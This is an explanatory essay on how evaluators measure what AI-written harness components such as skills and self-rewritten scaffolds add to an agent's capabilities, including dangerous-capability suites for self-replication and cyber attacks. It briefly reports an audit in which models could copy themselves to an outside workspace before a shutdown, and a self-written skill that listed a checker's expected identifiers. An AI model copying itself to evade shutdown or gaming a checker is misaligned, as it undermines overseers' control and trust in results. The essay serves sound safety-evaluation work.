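# Measuring what a generated component adds to an AI agent's capabilities

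## The agent, the generated component and the question being asked

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, with a language model choosing each step. It consists of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training produces. By itself, it only takes in text and puts out text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It supplies the instructions, runs the commands in the model's output, returns the results as new text, keeps the record of a long job and ends the process. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding products, are harnesses.

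Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is everything else (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). They call Σ the scaffold, as many researchers do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the layer that calls the model and "scaffold" for the instructions and tools the model works from. The wider sense of "harness", covering both layers, is more useful for measurement because a change to either layer can change what the agent gets done. Because a test of "an agent" always tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic points out, its score never measures the weights alone.

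### A script that stays behind

Suppose an agent is repairing a program, and one of the program's tests is flaky, meaning it passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code hasn't changed. When that test fails after an edit, the agent can't tell from the output whether the edit is wrong or the test misfired. So the agent writes a short script that runs the test in isolation from whatever was disturbing it. The script stays on disk, and the agent can run it in every later round to check whether an edit works. The agent can now confirm repairs that it couldn't confirm before, although its weights haven't changed.

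The example comes from *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* by Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026). They suspect that the set of changes an agent can reach may grow in this way while its model stays the same, but they did not run the experiment that would test this. The arrangement is ordinary, though. They point to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open framework for testing AI systems, whose built-in agent has a command line and Python inside a sandbox. That agent can write and run such a script during any test.

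Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) describes a smaller, real case. Staff kept seeing Claude, the company's model, write the same script to apply the company's styling to slides, so they asked Claude to save the script as a tool for itself. Claude could already do the job, and the saved file saves it from rewriting the script each time. The isolation script is supposed to do more than this, by enabling repairs the agent couldn't make before. An evaluator wants to distinguish these two effects.

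Both scripts count as components because they last. Ren and colleagues distinguish an agent's passing state (its current plan, the text of the conversation so far), which it normally discards when a task ends, from its configuration, which carries over. A script that the agent deletes when the task ends belongs with the passing state. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that they have no principled test for where reasoning ends and toolmaking begins, since writing a new unit test is reasoning about the code, yet running it works much like having a new tool. Persistence is still useful to an evaluator, who can provide a lasting file in some runs and withhold it in others.

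### How AI systems come to write parts of a harness

A generated component is a lasting part of the harness that an AI system wrote. The smallest common kind is the skill, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes as a folder holding a file of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. When the agent starts up, the harness shows the model only each skill's name and description, which take up about 50 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the description seems to fit the task, the model opens the full instructions, about 500 tokens, and reads the longer reference files only when it needs them. This lets an agent carry hundreds of skills without being overloaded, but it may never open a skill that works well.

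*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill more formally, as having four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that specifies what to do, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which the agent or another skill can call it. This distinguishes skills from tools, which perform a single operation; plans, which serve one session; and stored memories, which record what happened but don't specify how to act.

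People write many skills by hand, but an agent can also write its own. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, works through increasingly hard tasks, and whenever it succeeds at a new one, the solution becomes a candidate for its skill library. DEPS, another Minecraft agent, finds sub-goals that keep recurring in its plans and turns them into skills. Anthropic advises people to ask Claude to write up its successful approaches and common mistakes as a skill once a task is going well, and hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills unprompted. But on one early benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, self-written skills slightly lowered the success rate.

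Larger components are workflows, meaning code that fixes which model calls happen, in what order and with which prompts. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu and colleagues (2024) had workflows designed by what they call a meta agent, a language model that programs other agents. The meta agent starts from an archive of earlier designs. It describes a new idea in words, writes it as code, and reviews its draft twice to check that the idea is new. It then runs the design on validation tasks from the target domain and, if there are errors, revises the code up to five times. Each new design is added to the archive, and the next attempt builds on it. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) finds the same loop of sampling, evaluating and iterating in other systems, including AutoFlow and Weak-for-Strong.

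In that set-up the designer and the thing it designs are separate programs. In *Darwin Godel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine them in one program. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues' system tests changes instead of proving their benefit. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks some as parents, has each parent modify its own code, and tests the offspring on coding tasks. The search procedure, which selects the parents and maintains the archive, is the only part the agents can't change. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor that *SIA* (2026) describes, lets the system edit the rules of improvement too. *SIA* presents a system that retrains the weights as well as rewriting the harness, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't show what the new harness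 contributed.

By 2026 the whole harness had become fair game. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide it into four editable parts:

- the handling of context and memory
- the control of the agent's steps
- the interface through which the agent acts
- the checks that run before it stops

The surveyed systems mostly follow one cycle. An optimizer reads the records of past runs to find recurring failures, proposes code changes, tests the changed harness on validation tasks, and then either adopts or archives it. In some systems, such as Self-Harness, the agent's own model diagnoses failures and writes patches, and a patch is kept only if it brings gains in training without causing regressions on separate validation tasks. Other systems use an outside coding model. The resulting components are often mundane, such as a routine that breaks the agent out of a repeating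 loop or one that makes a system setting persist between commands. Turbo Harness instead trains a small model to write a custom patch for each incoming task, so no patch has to work beyond its own task, and the component to test is the patch-writing model.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) shows that a system of this type can start from very little. Its first harness is a single 49-line file containing a few sentences of instructions, a tool for running commands, and a loop that calls the model until it stops issuing commands. The agent attempts 60 tasks drawn from five benchmarks (standard test sets). The same model, running on the same harness, then receives the complete records of those attempts with their scores and rewrites the harness code. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness had grown to 430 lines after five such rounds,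 each with new tasks. The model had added routines for cutting off overlong output and condensing the history of a long job, as well as an independent review step. Nobody had told it to build any of these, and its weights never changed.

### What the evaluator is asking

The question about any such component is what the agent can do only with it, or does more often with it, when the model, tasks and budget are held fixed.

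Answering it takes two sets of runs. The baseline arm consists of runs of the agent without the component, and the component arm of runs of the same agent on the same tasks with the component available. Uplift is the component arm's result minus the baseline arm's. If p_i is the probability that the agent completes task i without the component, and q_i the probability that it does so with it, then over n tasks

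uplift in success rate = (1/n) × Σ (q_i − p_i).

A rise from 35% to 45% is an uplift of 10 percentage points. The evaluator has to estimate p_i and q_i from repeated runs, because the same agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next.

Any of the things held fixed could produce a difference by itself if it varied. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran two Claude models in the same harness on 55 software repairs. The weaker model fully solved 29–38% of them and the stronger 71–75%, so an unnoticed model upgrade between the arms could hide the effect of most components. Budget, meaning the attempts, time, tokens or money the agent may use, is the easiest of the three to overlook. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two independent attempts. If only the component arm gets the second attempt, a component that does nothing will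 appear to add 25 percentage points.

An average over tasks shows whether the agent now succeeds more often. It may not show a change in reach, the set of tasks that the agent can complete at all if it has many attempts. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, a component raises the success rate on one from 0% to 50%, lowers it on another from 100% to 50%, and leaves the rest unchanged. The average uplift is zero, but the agent can now complete a task it never completed before. If that task is breaking into a network, the zero is badly misleading. Conversely, a component like the slide script may make familiar work more reliable without extending the agent's reach.

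Autonomy concerns how much work the agent can complete without human intervention, and how long that work would take a skilled person. Suppose an agent finishes a job in both arms, but someone had to correct it twice in the baseline arm. Counting finished jobs would show no uplift, even though the agent needed no corrections when it had the component. Small gains in reliability matter a good deal in long jobs, because many steps must succeed in a row. If each step succeeds 75% of the time, three in a row succeed about 42% of the time. Raising the rate per step to 90% raises that figure to about 73%.

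### Two questions that are easy to confuse with this one

Whether a component is correct is a separate question from what it adds to the agent. A script can do what its description promises and add nothing because the agent managed well enough without it, while a script with a bug may still get an agent past an obstacle. In Xu's experiment, every new version of the harness had to pass engineering checks, including a full task run with a mock model in place of the real one. The harness produced with GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 5 points above the 49-line original on tasks kept out of the process. The same procedure with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model of the same family, produced a harness that passed the checks but scored below the original.

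Uplift also doesn't measure how dangerous the agent is in absolute terms. A component that raises success at a harmful task from 1% to 6% multiplies it by six, but the agent may still be mostly useless for that task. If the success rate is 90% both with and without the component, uplift is zero, yet the agent is a concern either way. An evaluator deciding on release needs to know the absolute success rate as well as the uplift.

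The measured level depends on how hard the evaluator tried. Elicitation is the deliberate effort to get a system's best performance through better prompts, more attempts, better tools or fixing whatever broke. Without it, a low score could mean that the agent lacks the ability or that the tester gave up early. The big developers accept this in their published safety policies, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues quote. Google DeepMind's policy calls for "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", and OpenAI's treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge later.

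Anyone who obtains a generated component gets the extra performance, so it makes little practical difference whether we call the component just elicitation. In a sense every harness is just elicitation, because with fixed weights it can only draw out what the model already had.

The tasks that matter most for safety come from dangerous-capability suites, which are collections of tasks that together measure an ability that could cause serious harm, such as attacking computer networks. These tasks simulate the real activity. For example, the agent might attack a practice network in a sandbox while a program checks whether it got in. The self-improving systems described above were developed on other kinds of tasks. Xu's ten benchmarks include software repair, office documents, banking support and web research, and none was designed to test dangerous abilities. A 5-point gain on such tasks doesn't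 show how much the same harness would improve an agent's ability to attack a network.

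## Building two arms that differ only in the component

Keeping everything but the component the same in both arms is hard, because a component can change how long the agent works, what it reads and which programs it can call. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large paired comparison in enough detail to follow each step, including some of the mistakes. Its main result is about curated skills, which contributors wrote from experience or took from public collections, but the same method can be used to test generated components.

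### One task, two arms

Each of the 87 SkillsBench tasks has a written instruction, a set of data files, a reference solution that the agent never sees, and an automatic checker that passes or fails the agent's output. The tasks range from repairing software builds to finding intrusions in network traffic. The contributors estimate that all but six would each take a specialist at least an hour without AI.

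For every run, the evaluation software builds a fresh container, an isolated system with its own files and programs, from a recipe that pins the software versions. The container has no skills folder in the baseline arm and the complete folder for that task in the component arm, where the harness shows the agent the skills' names and descriptions in the usual way. The instruction is identical in both arms and never names a skill. The agent works until it submits something, the checker scores the result, and the software deletes the container so nothing carries over.

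Li and colleagues ran each combination of task, arm and configuration three times, where a configuration is one model in one harness. With 18 configurations, 87 tasks and 2 arms, that comes to 18 × 87 × 2 × 3 = 9,396 runs. They needed the repeats even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token.

To score an arm, they average the three runs of each task and then average over the tasks. If r_A is the resulting pass rate in the baseline arm and r_B the pass rate in the component arm, uplift is r_B − r_A, as before. They also report

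normalized gain g = uplift / (1 − r_A),

which is the share of the remaining failures that the component removes. On average, the curated skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, an uplift of 16.6 percentage points, with a mean normalized gain of 25.5%. All 18 configurations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Four of them, all in the open-source harness OpenHands, show how the two measures can diverge:

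| Model | Baseline arm | Component arm | Uplift | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | +25.7 pp | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 pp | 32.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | +16.8 pp | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | +4.1 pp | 4.9% |

MiniMax M2.7 gained slightly more than GPT-5.5 in percentage points, but GPT-5.5 started with fewer failures, so its normalized gain is much higher. Normalized gain becomes misleading when the baseline score is close to 100%. A rise from 96% to 98% is a normalized gain of 50% because it removes half of the remaining failures. Li and colleagues advise reading normalized gain only alongside the difference in percentage points. On a dangerous-capability suite where the baseline agent nearly always fails, the two measures are almost the same.

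Both arms should run the same tasks because tasks differ widely. On one intrusion-detection task, the pass rate across all configurations rose from zero to 81.5% with skills. On another security task, which used the network monitor Suricata, it fell by 7.4 points (four of 54 runs). If the two arms had used different tasks, the mix of tasks could easily have produced a 16-point difference even without any skills.

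That 16.6-point average is also a poor estimate of what an arbitrary skill would add, because it comes from good skills on tasks that suit them. The maintainers chose skills from the top quarter of their quality scale and rejected candidate tasks on which the two arms didn't measurably differ.

### What has to match

Token use is the hardest thing to match, because the component changes how many tokens the agent uses. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands, the average SkillsBench run used 1.8 million tokens without skills and 4.0 million with them. The pass rate rose by 19 points, and some of that gain may have come from the extra tokens. With Claude Opus 4.7 in the same harness, token use fell from 1.8 million to 1.1 million while the pass rate rose by 11 points, so extra tokens can't explain that gain.

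Whether to correct for this depends on which effect the evaluator wants to measure. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, distinguishes the total effect of installing a component from its effect under a common budget. The total effect includes the extra tokens, because the component causes the agent to use them. To measure the second effect, the evaluator has to set the budget in advance, because the amount a run actually uses is one of its results. The two effects can differ widely. Zhang describes experiments by Hajimiri and colleagues on web-browsing agents, in which the gains from added components often vanished once the plain agent had 15 steps instead of 10 and a trimmed version of each page. The budgets were only roughly equal, but the results still show that such changes to the plain agent can help as much as adding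 a component.

A sensible default is to give both arms the same cap, set high enough that agents rarely hit it, and to report each arm's actual usage. If agents often hit the cap, a component that only saves steps will look like one that adds ability. In *FinSkillBench*, a benchmark of investment-management tasks, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) allowed 12 turns per run, and 21% of runs used them all (about half of those came from a single model that almost never finished). They counted runs without a valid answer as failures, and they warn that dropping such runs inflates the scores. Dropping them can also bias the comparison between arms, because it hides the harm when the component leads the agent into long procedures that it can't finish. Li and colleagues' rule has a milder form of this weakness, since they count a timed-out run as a failure only when they have no completed run to replace it.

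Some mismatches between arms are accidental. In a side experiment with skills that the agents wrote for themselves, Li and colleagues ran Claude Code at "max" reasoning effort but had run the baseline at "high". Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before acting, and it can change scores by itself. The session that wrote the skills also shared a sandbox with the session that used them, so files from the first could help or hinder the second.

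Network access also needs an explicit rule. Every SkillsBench task specifies whether the agent gets no network, the open internet, or a fixed list of sites. An agent with open access might find a published solution, and a live site may change between the two arms' runs. Bek and colleagues note that the provider's model versions and request routing also shift over time, which is a good reason to run the two arms side by side instead of reusing last month's baseline.

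### Which tools the baseline agent keeps

Many components bundle instructions with working code. The *FinSkillBench* skills contain written procedures and tested Python programs, such as a solver that finds the best portfolio under given constraints. Bek and colleagues warn that the comparison is confounded if the baseline agent can call the same solver, because both arms then have the most useful part of the component and the measured uplift shrinks. So they withheld the solvers from the baseline arm. In one harness, the mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.366 without skills to 0.528 with them. In a second harness, it rose from 0.354 to 0.679.

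This fixes one problem, but nobody can tell from those figures how much the documents contributed and how much the solvers did. Bek and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a design with four arms (neither, tools only, documents only, both), which they leave to future work.

Anything the AI system wrote should go only into the component arm, and anything that already existed should go into both arms. If a generated skill consists of instructions for using an existing network scanner, the baseline agent must have the scanner too. Otherwise the evaluator will credit the instructions with what the scanner can do. If the AI system also wrote the scanner, the baseline agent must not have it.

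Evaluators also differ in how they remove the component. Li and colleagues delete the folder. Bek and colleagues keep the search function but give it nothing to search, so the agent's interface stays the same. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) describes a baseline in which the skill stays installed but the prompt forbids the agent to open it. This is the weakest of these options because the baseline agent gets an extra instruction and may still learn something from the skill's name.

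Evaluators should freeze the component itself, including its layout. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 82 SkillsBench tasks and wrote each task's skills in two layouts with the same content, either a single file or a short file pointing to several supporting ones. They kept the harness, model, reasoning setting, checker and time limit fixed and ran each task five times per condition. Agents passed 29.0% of runs with no skill, 42.0% with the single file and 46.1% with the split version. The 4-point gap between the layouts could be chance, but the layout did change how agents behaved, since they opened about four files per run with the split version and one with the single file. An evaluator who tidies up a generated skill before testing it may therefore be testing a different component. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026)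 guards against this by recording a hash of each original file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does.

### An inert component and a known-good one

Even a comparison between perfectly matched arms can't show what about the component helped or hurt. Any skill adds text to the model's context, and added text can change the model's behaviour whatever the text is about. The effect can be large. In *EconSkills* (2026), which tests web agents on live economic data, agents succeeded in 41.0% of runs with no help and in 7.0% when the prompt included a raw record of an earlier run. Many of the agents given the record stopped early.

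The remedy is a third arm with an inert component, one of the same length and format but with irrelevant content. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) gives a clear example. Agents doing data-science tasks passed 68.3% of the time with no skill and 67.5% with a full generated skill. A third group got a skill of matching length about office supplies and passed 66.9% of the time. The uplift splits into two parts:

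67.5 − 68.3 = (67.5 − 66.9) + (66.9 − 68.3)

−0.8 = +0.6 − 1.4

The first part is the effect of the data-science content compared with irrelevant text, and the second is the effect of the irrelevant text itself. Both are small enough to be noise, so the experiment gives no evidence that the generated content helped. The inert arm can't replace the baseline, because the generated skill looks slightly useful when compared only with the office-supplies text, even though an agent with no skill did at least as well.

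*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), which examines a skill for writing code, argues that a placebo of matching length should be a default control, which it isn't yet. Li and colleagues didn't use one, and they acknowledge that some of their gain could come from having more context of any kind. Extra context alone is unlikely to explain the cases where curated skills took agents from near zero to above 80%, but it could account for a few points of the average gain.

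In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) give agents a small library of skills to search, and use several inert or faulty versions of it as controls, each isolating something different. In one, the search works but returns nothing usable, which isolates the effect of having a search tool. In others, it returns filler text, skills on unrelated subjects, or skills with deliberate errors. An agent that does just as well with the faulty skills as with the sound ones probably isn't following the skills. For a generated program, a rough equivalent of filler would be a script with a similar name and length that runs without error but produces nothing useful.

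A fourth arm, using a human-written component known to work on these tasks, checks whether the test can detect uplift at all. Without it, if the generated component shows no uplift, the component may be useless, or the test may have been unable to detect uplift from anything because the tasks were too hard for this agent or the harness failed to load the folder. In *FinSkillBench*, skills that agents wrote for themselves changed the mean score by only 0.005, while human-written packages raised it by 0.162 on the same tasks. The test could therefore detect an improvement, so the near-zero result is evidence that the self-written skills added little. In SkillsBench, the curated skills provide the same check for self-written ones, which scored below the baseline.

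The known-good component should have an effect of roughly the size and type that the evaluator cares about. A component that raises success by 60 points can show that the test detects an effect that large, but it gives little assurance that the test would detect a 5-point effect.

### Having the component and using it

Agents often don't open a component that is available to them. In SkillsBench, agents opened at least one of the task's skills in 46% to 99% of runs, depending on the configuration. As *Skill Roulette* (2026) points out, a successful run doesn't show that the agent opened the relevant skill or followed it.

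So there are two effects to estimate. The availability effect is the change from having the component within reach, and it is what the paired comparison measures. The use effect is the change in those runs where the agent opens it. If π is the share of runs with use, then

uplift = π × D_used + (1 − π) × D_unused,

where each D is the average difference from the baseline arm within that group of runs. Suppose the uplift is 3 percentage points and the agent opened the component in 20% of runs. If unused components have no effect, D_unused is zero and D_used = 3 / 0.2 = 15 points. A result that looked negligible turns out to be a sizeable gain in a minority of runs.

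The assumption fails whenever the component affects runs in which the agent doesn't open it. A skill's description alone may be a useful hint or a distraction. The agent can also waste steps searching for a component and then rejecting it. Zhang cites work by Tank and Nama, who found tasks that agents failed once skills were installed, even though the agents opened none of the skills. Tank and Nama ran each condition only once per task, so chance may explain some of those failures.

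Even small effects of this sort matter because they apply to most runs. If the component's presence lowers the score by 1 point in the 80% of runs where the agent doesn't open it, the use effect in the example becomes (3 + 0.8) / 0.2 = 19 points. If the description raises the score by 3 points in every run, whether or not the agent opens the component, then opening it adds nothing more. To measure these effects, an evaluator can add an arm that contains the names and descriptions but no contents, as Cho and Park propose.

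Looking directly at the runs where the agent used the component can't replace the algebra, because the agent chose those runs. Cho and Park tested 17 models on short programming and mathematics problems. Several did better on problems where they retrieved a skill than on problems where they didn't, but did worse on the problems where they retrieved one than they had without skills. In one set of 80 programming problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 retrieved skills for the easier ones, so it scored 31.6 points higher on those than on the rest. But it scored 9.1 points higher on those same problems with skills switched off than with them on.

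Comparing each problem with its own baseline run removes the difference in difficulty, but Zhang shows that it still doesn't isolate the use effect. In Zhang's example, every task has a 50% chance of success in both arms and the component does nothing, but the agent opens it only in the runs that will succeed, and in all of them. Those runs have a 100% success rate and their independent baseline runs have 50%, so the component appears to add 50 points. Real agents don't behave this neatly, but they might well open a skill more often after an early mistake, which would make a harmless skill look harmful. Dividing the overall uplift by the rate of use avoids this problem because it compares whole arms, and it correctly gives zero in Zhang's example. However, it relies on the assumption about unused components.

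In the SkillsBench runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands, the agent opened a skill 54% of the time and passed 68.7% of those runs. That leaves a pass rate of about 34% for the other runs, almost exactly the baseline arm's 33.8%. The match doesn't show that unopened skills have no effect, because the baseline figure covers all the tasks and the 34% covers only the runs where the agent chose not to open a skill. If those runs were mostly on easier tasks, a 34% pass rate could be a sign of harm. The 19-point uplift would imply that using a skill adds about 35 points only if unopened skills had no effect.

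The availability effect describes what the agent will do if someone installs the component and does nothing else to get it used. But anyone who wants it used can paste it into the prompt or order the agent to open it. For a safety decision, a low rate of use is therefore weak reassurance, and an evaluator who finds one should add an arm in which the agent has to use the component. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) describes a less strict test, which first makes each skill the only one in the workspace, so that the agent can't pick a different one, and then places it among plausible alternatives. This doesn't replace forced use, because the agent can still ignore a lone skill.

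### Keeping the answers out of the component

A matched comparison can still measure the wrong thing if the component contains answers to the test, a problem called leakage. If a skill lists the numbers that the checker expects, the component arm will score very well, but the result won't measure how much the skill helps on new tasks.

Li and colleagues guard against leakage in several ways. Contributors are supposed to write or choose skills independently of the benchmark, for a whole class of problems. The skills may not contain a task's filenames, paths, constants or expected outputs, nor a sequence of commands that solves it, nor references to particular test cases. An AI agent screens each submission for violations, and those that fail are rejected. Human reviewers then check the skills again and look for shortcuts in the task, such as editing the input data or reading answers out of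 the test files. Of 400 submitted tasks, 87 passed the whole review, though most of its criteria did not concern leakage.

These gates catch copied answers better than they catch subtler help. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found skills that specified the exact file format the checker inspects or the property it tests for. Much real expertise consists of knowing such requirements. Still, a skill like this may improve the agent's score more than its grasp of the underlying problem, and I would want to know how much of the gain remains under a different checker.

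Generated components carry a greater risk of containing information about the test, because the system that writes them often works from records of earlier attempts. One self-written skill in SkillsBench listed the identifiers that the checker looked for. The evaluator should split the tasks before any component exists, let the writing system see only one part, and test on the other, as Xu did with the self-rewriting harness. The *EconSkills* experiment did this for skills extracted from earlier runs. On 100 held-out variants of the original tasks, with three runs each, a matching skill raised success from 41.0% to 49.3%. It turned 46 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures. The gain shows that the skills transfer to close variants of familiar tasks, but it may not extend further. The held-out tasks also become a less reliable test if developers revise the component each time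 they see its score on them, because information about the test gradually gets into the component.

### Checking the scorer

The checker determines every pass and fail, so the evaluator has to test it before trusting the results from either arm. The basic test is to run the checker on a solution known to be correct. Every SkillsBench task comes with a reference solution, and the maintainers reject a task unless that solution passes all the checks. A pass shows that the task is solvable and that the checker accepts at least one correct answer.

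Scoring errors don't necessarily cancel out between the two arms, for example when a checker rejects some acceptable answers. One SkillsBench task asks for the mass of an object from a 3D scan, and the result depends on the units the agent assumes. The checker at first rejected answers based on millimetres, and the maintainers later changed it to accept them. The curated skill for this task warns against assuming millimetres. With the old checker, an agent could score higher with the skill just because the skill steered it away from an acceptable answer that the checker rejected.

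The stored answers can also be wrong. Bek and colleagues recomputed theirs from the original inputs for 320 tasks and fixed two bugs before the main runs. In one, the program had calculated the answers to "unconstrained" portfolio problems with constraints switched on, so an agent that solved those problems correctly would have failed. They also point out that a scorer that only checks whether a portfolio obeys its constraints could reward one that is far from the best.

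The danger of finding a false effect is greater when a language model grades the work against a written rubric. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* reports that a model judge can create an apparent effect from a skill's vocabulary, and recommends using an objective test of correctness alongside any rubric. Any scorer should also be tested on solutions known to be wrong, including an empty submission, and on correct solutions that take a different route from the reference. These tests should be run in both arms' containers, because the component arm has extra files and sometimes extra software, either of which could break the scorer before the agent has done anything.

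## Choosing the comparison tasks

Even with perfectly matched arms and error-free scoring, an experiment can't show uplift on a task that the agent always completes without the component, or on one where the component has nothing to offer. The choice of tasks therefore determines which effects the experiment can detect. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, tested seven models with and without human-written skills on 607 tasks, and the average gain was small for every model. In the same runs, with the same skills, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gained 31.1 percentage points on 103 of those tasks, which the researchers selected using the results.

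### Four groups of tasks

An evaluator who wants to know whether a component makes an agent more dangerous needs tasks of four kinds:

- home tasks, the work that the component's maker had in mind
- matched tasks, which come from dangerous-capability suites and which the component's functions could plausibly serve
- unlinked tasks, which come from the same suites but have no obvious connection to the component
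- control tasks, ordinary work that the component shouldn't affect

Home tasks show whether the component works. If it adds nothing on them, it may be broken or the agent may not be opening it, so finding no gain on the dangerous tasks is hardly reassuring. But as with Xu's benchmarks, a gain on home tasks doesn't predict a gain on dangerous ones.

The comparison includes unlinked tasks because people are bad at listing every route to harm. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluators will probably overlook some routes that both malicious people and autonomous AI systems may find. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection AI's first open-weight model, describes how the company used an automated auditor to put models in situations where they could weaken a control over themselves. In one scenario,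 the model could copy itself to an outside workspace before a shutdown that would cut its job short. Several of the models that never did so hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A generated skill that compares the work remaining with the time available has ordinary office uses, but it might be enough to change that result. These audits measure what a model is inclined to do, not what it can do, but a capability test could produce a similar surprise.

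An evaluator who runs many unlinked tasks will see some improve by chance, so a gain on one of them is tentative until fresh runs confirm it.

Control tasks help reveal mistakes in the experiment. If a skill for reading log files also raises scores on logic puzzles by 5 points, then either the skill is more general than expected or the two arms differ in some other way, such as a higher reasoning setting. The agent must solve the puzzles only some of the time, because puzzles it always solves or always fails can't show a difference between the arms.

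### From functions to threat steps

To find the matched tasks, the evaluator lists what the component does and the steps of a threat scenario, then looks for steps the component could help with. The evaluator should describe the component's effects rather than its purpose, because "keeps a program running after the session ends" might match a dangerous step that "helps with software builds" would not.

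In this example, the component is a harmless helper with four functions, which an agent that repairs long software builds has written for itself. The scenario is self-replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers. RepliBench, a suite from the UK AI Security Institute, has tasks for four stages of self-replication, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the best model's score at each stage.

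| Function of the build helper | Stage it could serve | Best score at that stage, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Resumes interrupted downloads of large files | Obtaining weights | 80% |
| (no match) | Obtaining compute | 84% |
| Finds the first real error in a long log | Replicating onto compute | 46% |
| Restarts a program if it crashes | Persisting on compute | 70% |
| Keeps notes so that a new session can continue | Any long sequence of stages | not given |

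Obtaining compute includes buying time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. None of the helper's functions is relevant to these tasks, so they go into the unlinked group. Tasks from the other three stages go into the matched group, along with at least one task that spans several consecutive stages, because the note-keeping function may help only with tasks of that kind.

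How well the helper's function matches a task is a poor guide to how much it will improve the results. The helper will matter most where it removes whatever is stopping the agent, so the evaluator should read some failed baseline runs before choosing tasks. For example, if agents fail to install their software on a new machine, the log function could help a lot if they are misreading the error messages, but it won't help if they lack a password. The evaluator should also write down which tasks ought to improve before running the component arm, because it is easy to invent a link afterwards for whichever task happened to gain.

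### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

If the baseline agent completes a task with probability p, the component can raise that probability by at most 1 − p. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time can gain at most 3 percentage points, which is a ceiling effect. A very hard task can produce a floor effect, where the component brings the agent much closer to a solution but the success rate stays at zero.

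Reflection AI's cyber evaluation consists of 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the security company Irregular, in which the agent must break into a practice system and recover a hidden string called the flag. The agent works alone in a sandbox, may issue up to 1,000 commands, and gets credit only for the exact flag. Irregular rates 14 of the challenges as easy, 21 as medium, 14 as hard and one as expert. Most of the models that Reflection AI compared solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges and roughly half to two-thirds of the medium ones. Each solved between one and six of the hard ones, and only one model solved the expert challenge.

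Suppose an agent always solves the 14 easy challenges and never solves the 15 hardest, and a component raises its success rate by 20 percentage points on each of the 21 in between. The average over the suite rises by 21 × 20 / 50 = 8.4 points, less than half the gain on those 21 challenges. Reporting results by difficulty avoids this dilution.

The ceiling depends on the agent as well as the task. Beam solved only 9 of the 14 easy challenges, so a component could still have shown uplift on them with Beam, but not with most of the other agents. A published difficulty rating gives a first estimate of how much room a task leaves for improvement, but a few pilot runs of the baseline agent give a better one.

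The set should still include tasks that the baseline agent never solves. They are poor at detecting small improvements, but only they can show an entirely new ability. A sensible mix has many tasks of medium difficulty and some that are much harder.

Floor effects can also make a comparison look more informative than it is. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. (This measures what a model adds to a person, rather than what a component adds to an agent.) Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. Kimi's group averaged 6.6 and Beam's 0.4, but one participant scored about 85% of the points in Kimi's group. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help, which is fair for this task under these conditions. It also sees evidence of a slight safety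 advantage for Beam, but too many participants scored zero for the test to support that.

### Credit for partial progress

Scoring milestones can reveal partial progress when an agent doesn't complete the task. The AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, networks of computers that imitate the target of an attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that ends with the theft of data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. Each model gets five runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and the score depends on how many milestones it reaches.

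With so few runs, the milestones make a big difference. Suppose the agent has the same chance s of passing each milestone once it has passed the ones before. Then

chance of completing the range = s⁹

expected number of milestones = s + s² + … + s⁹.

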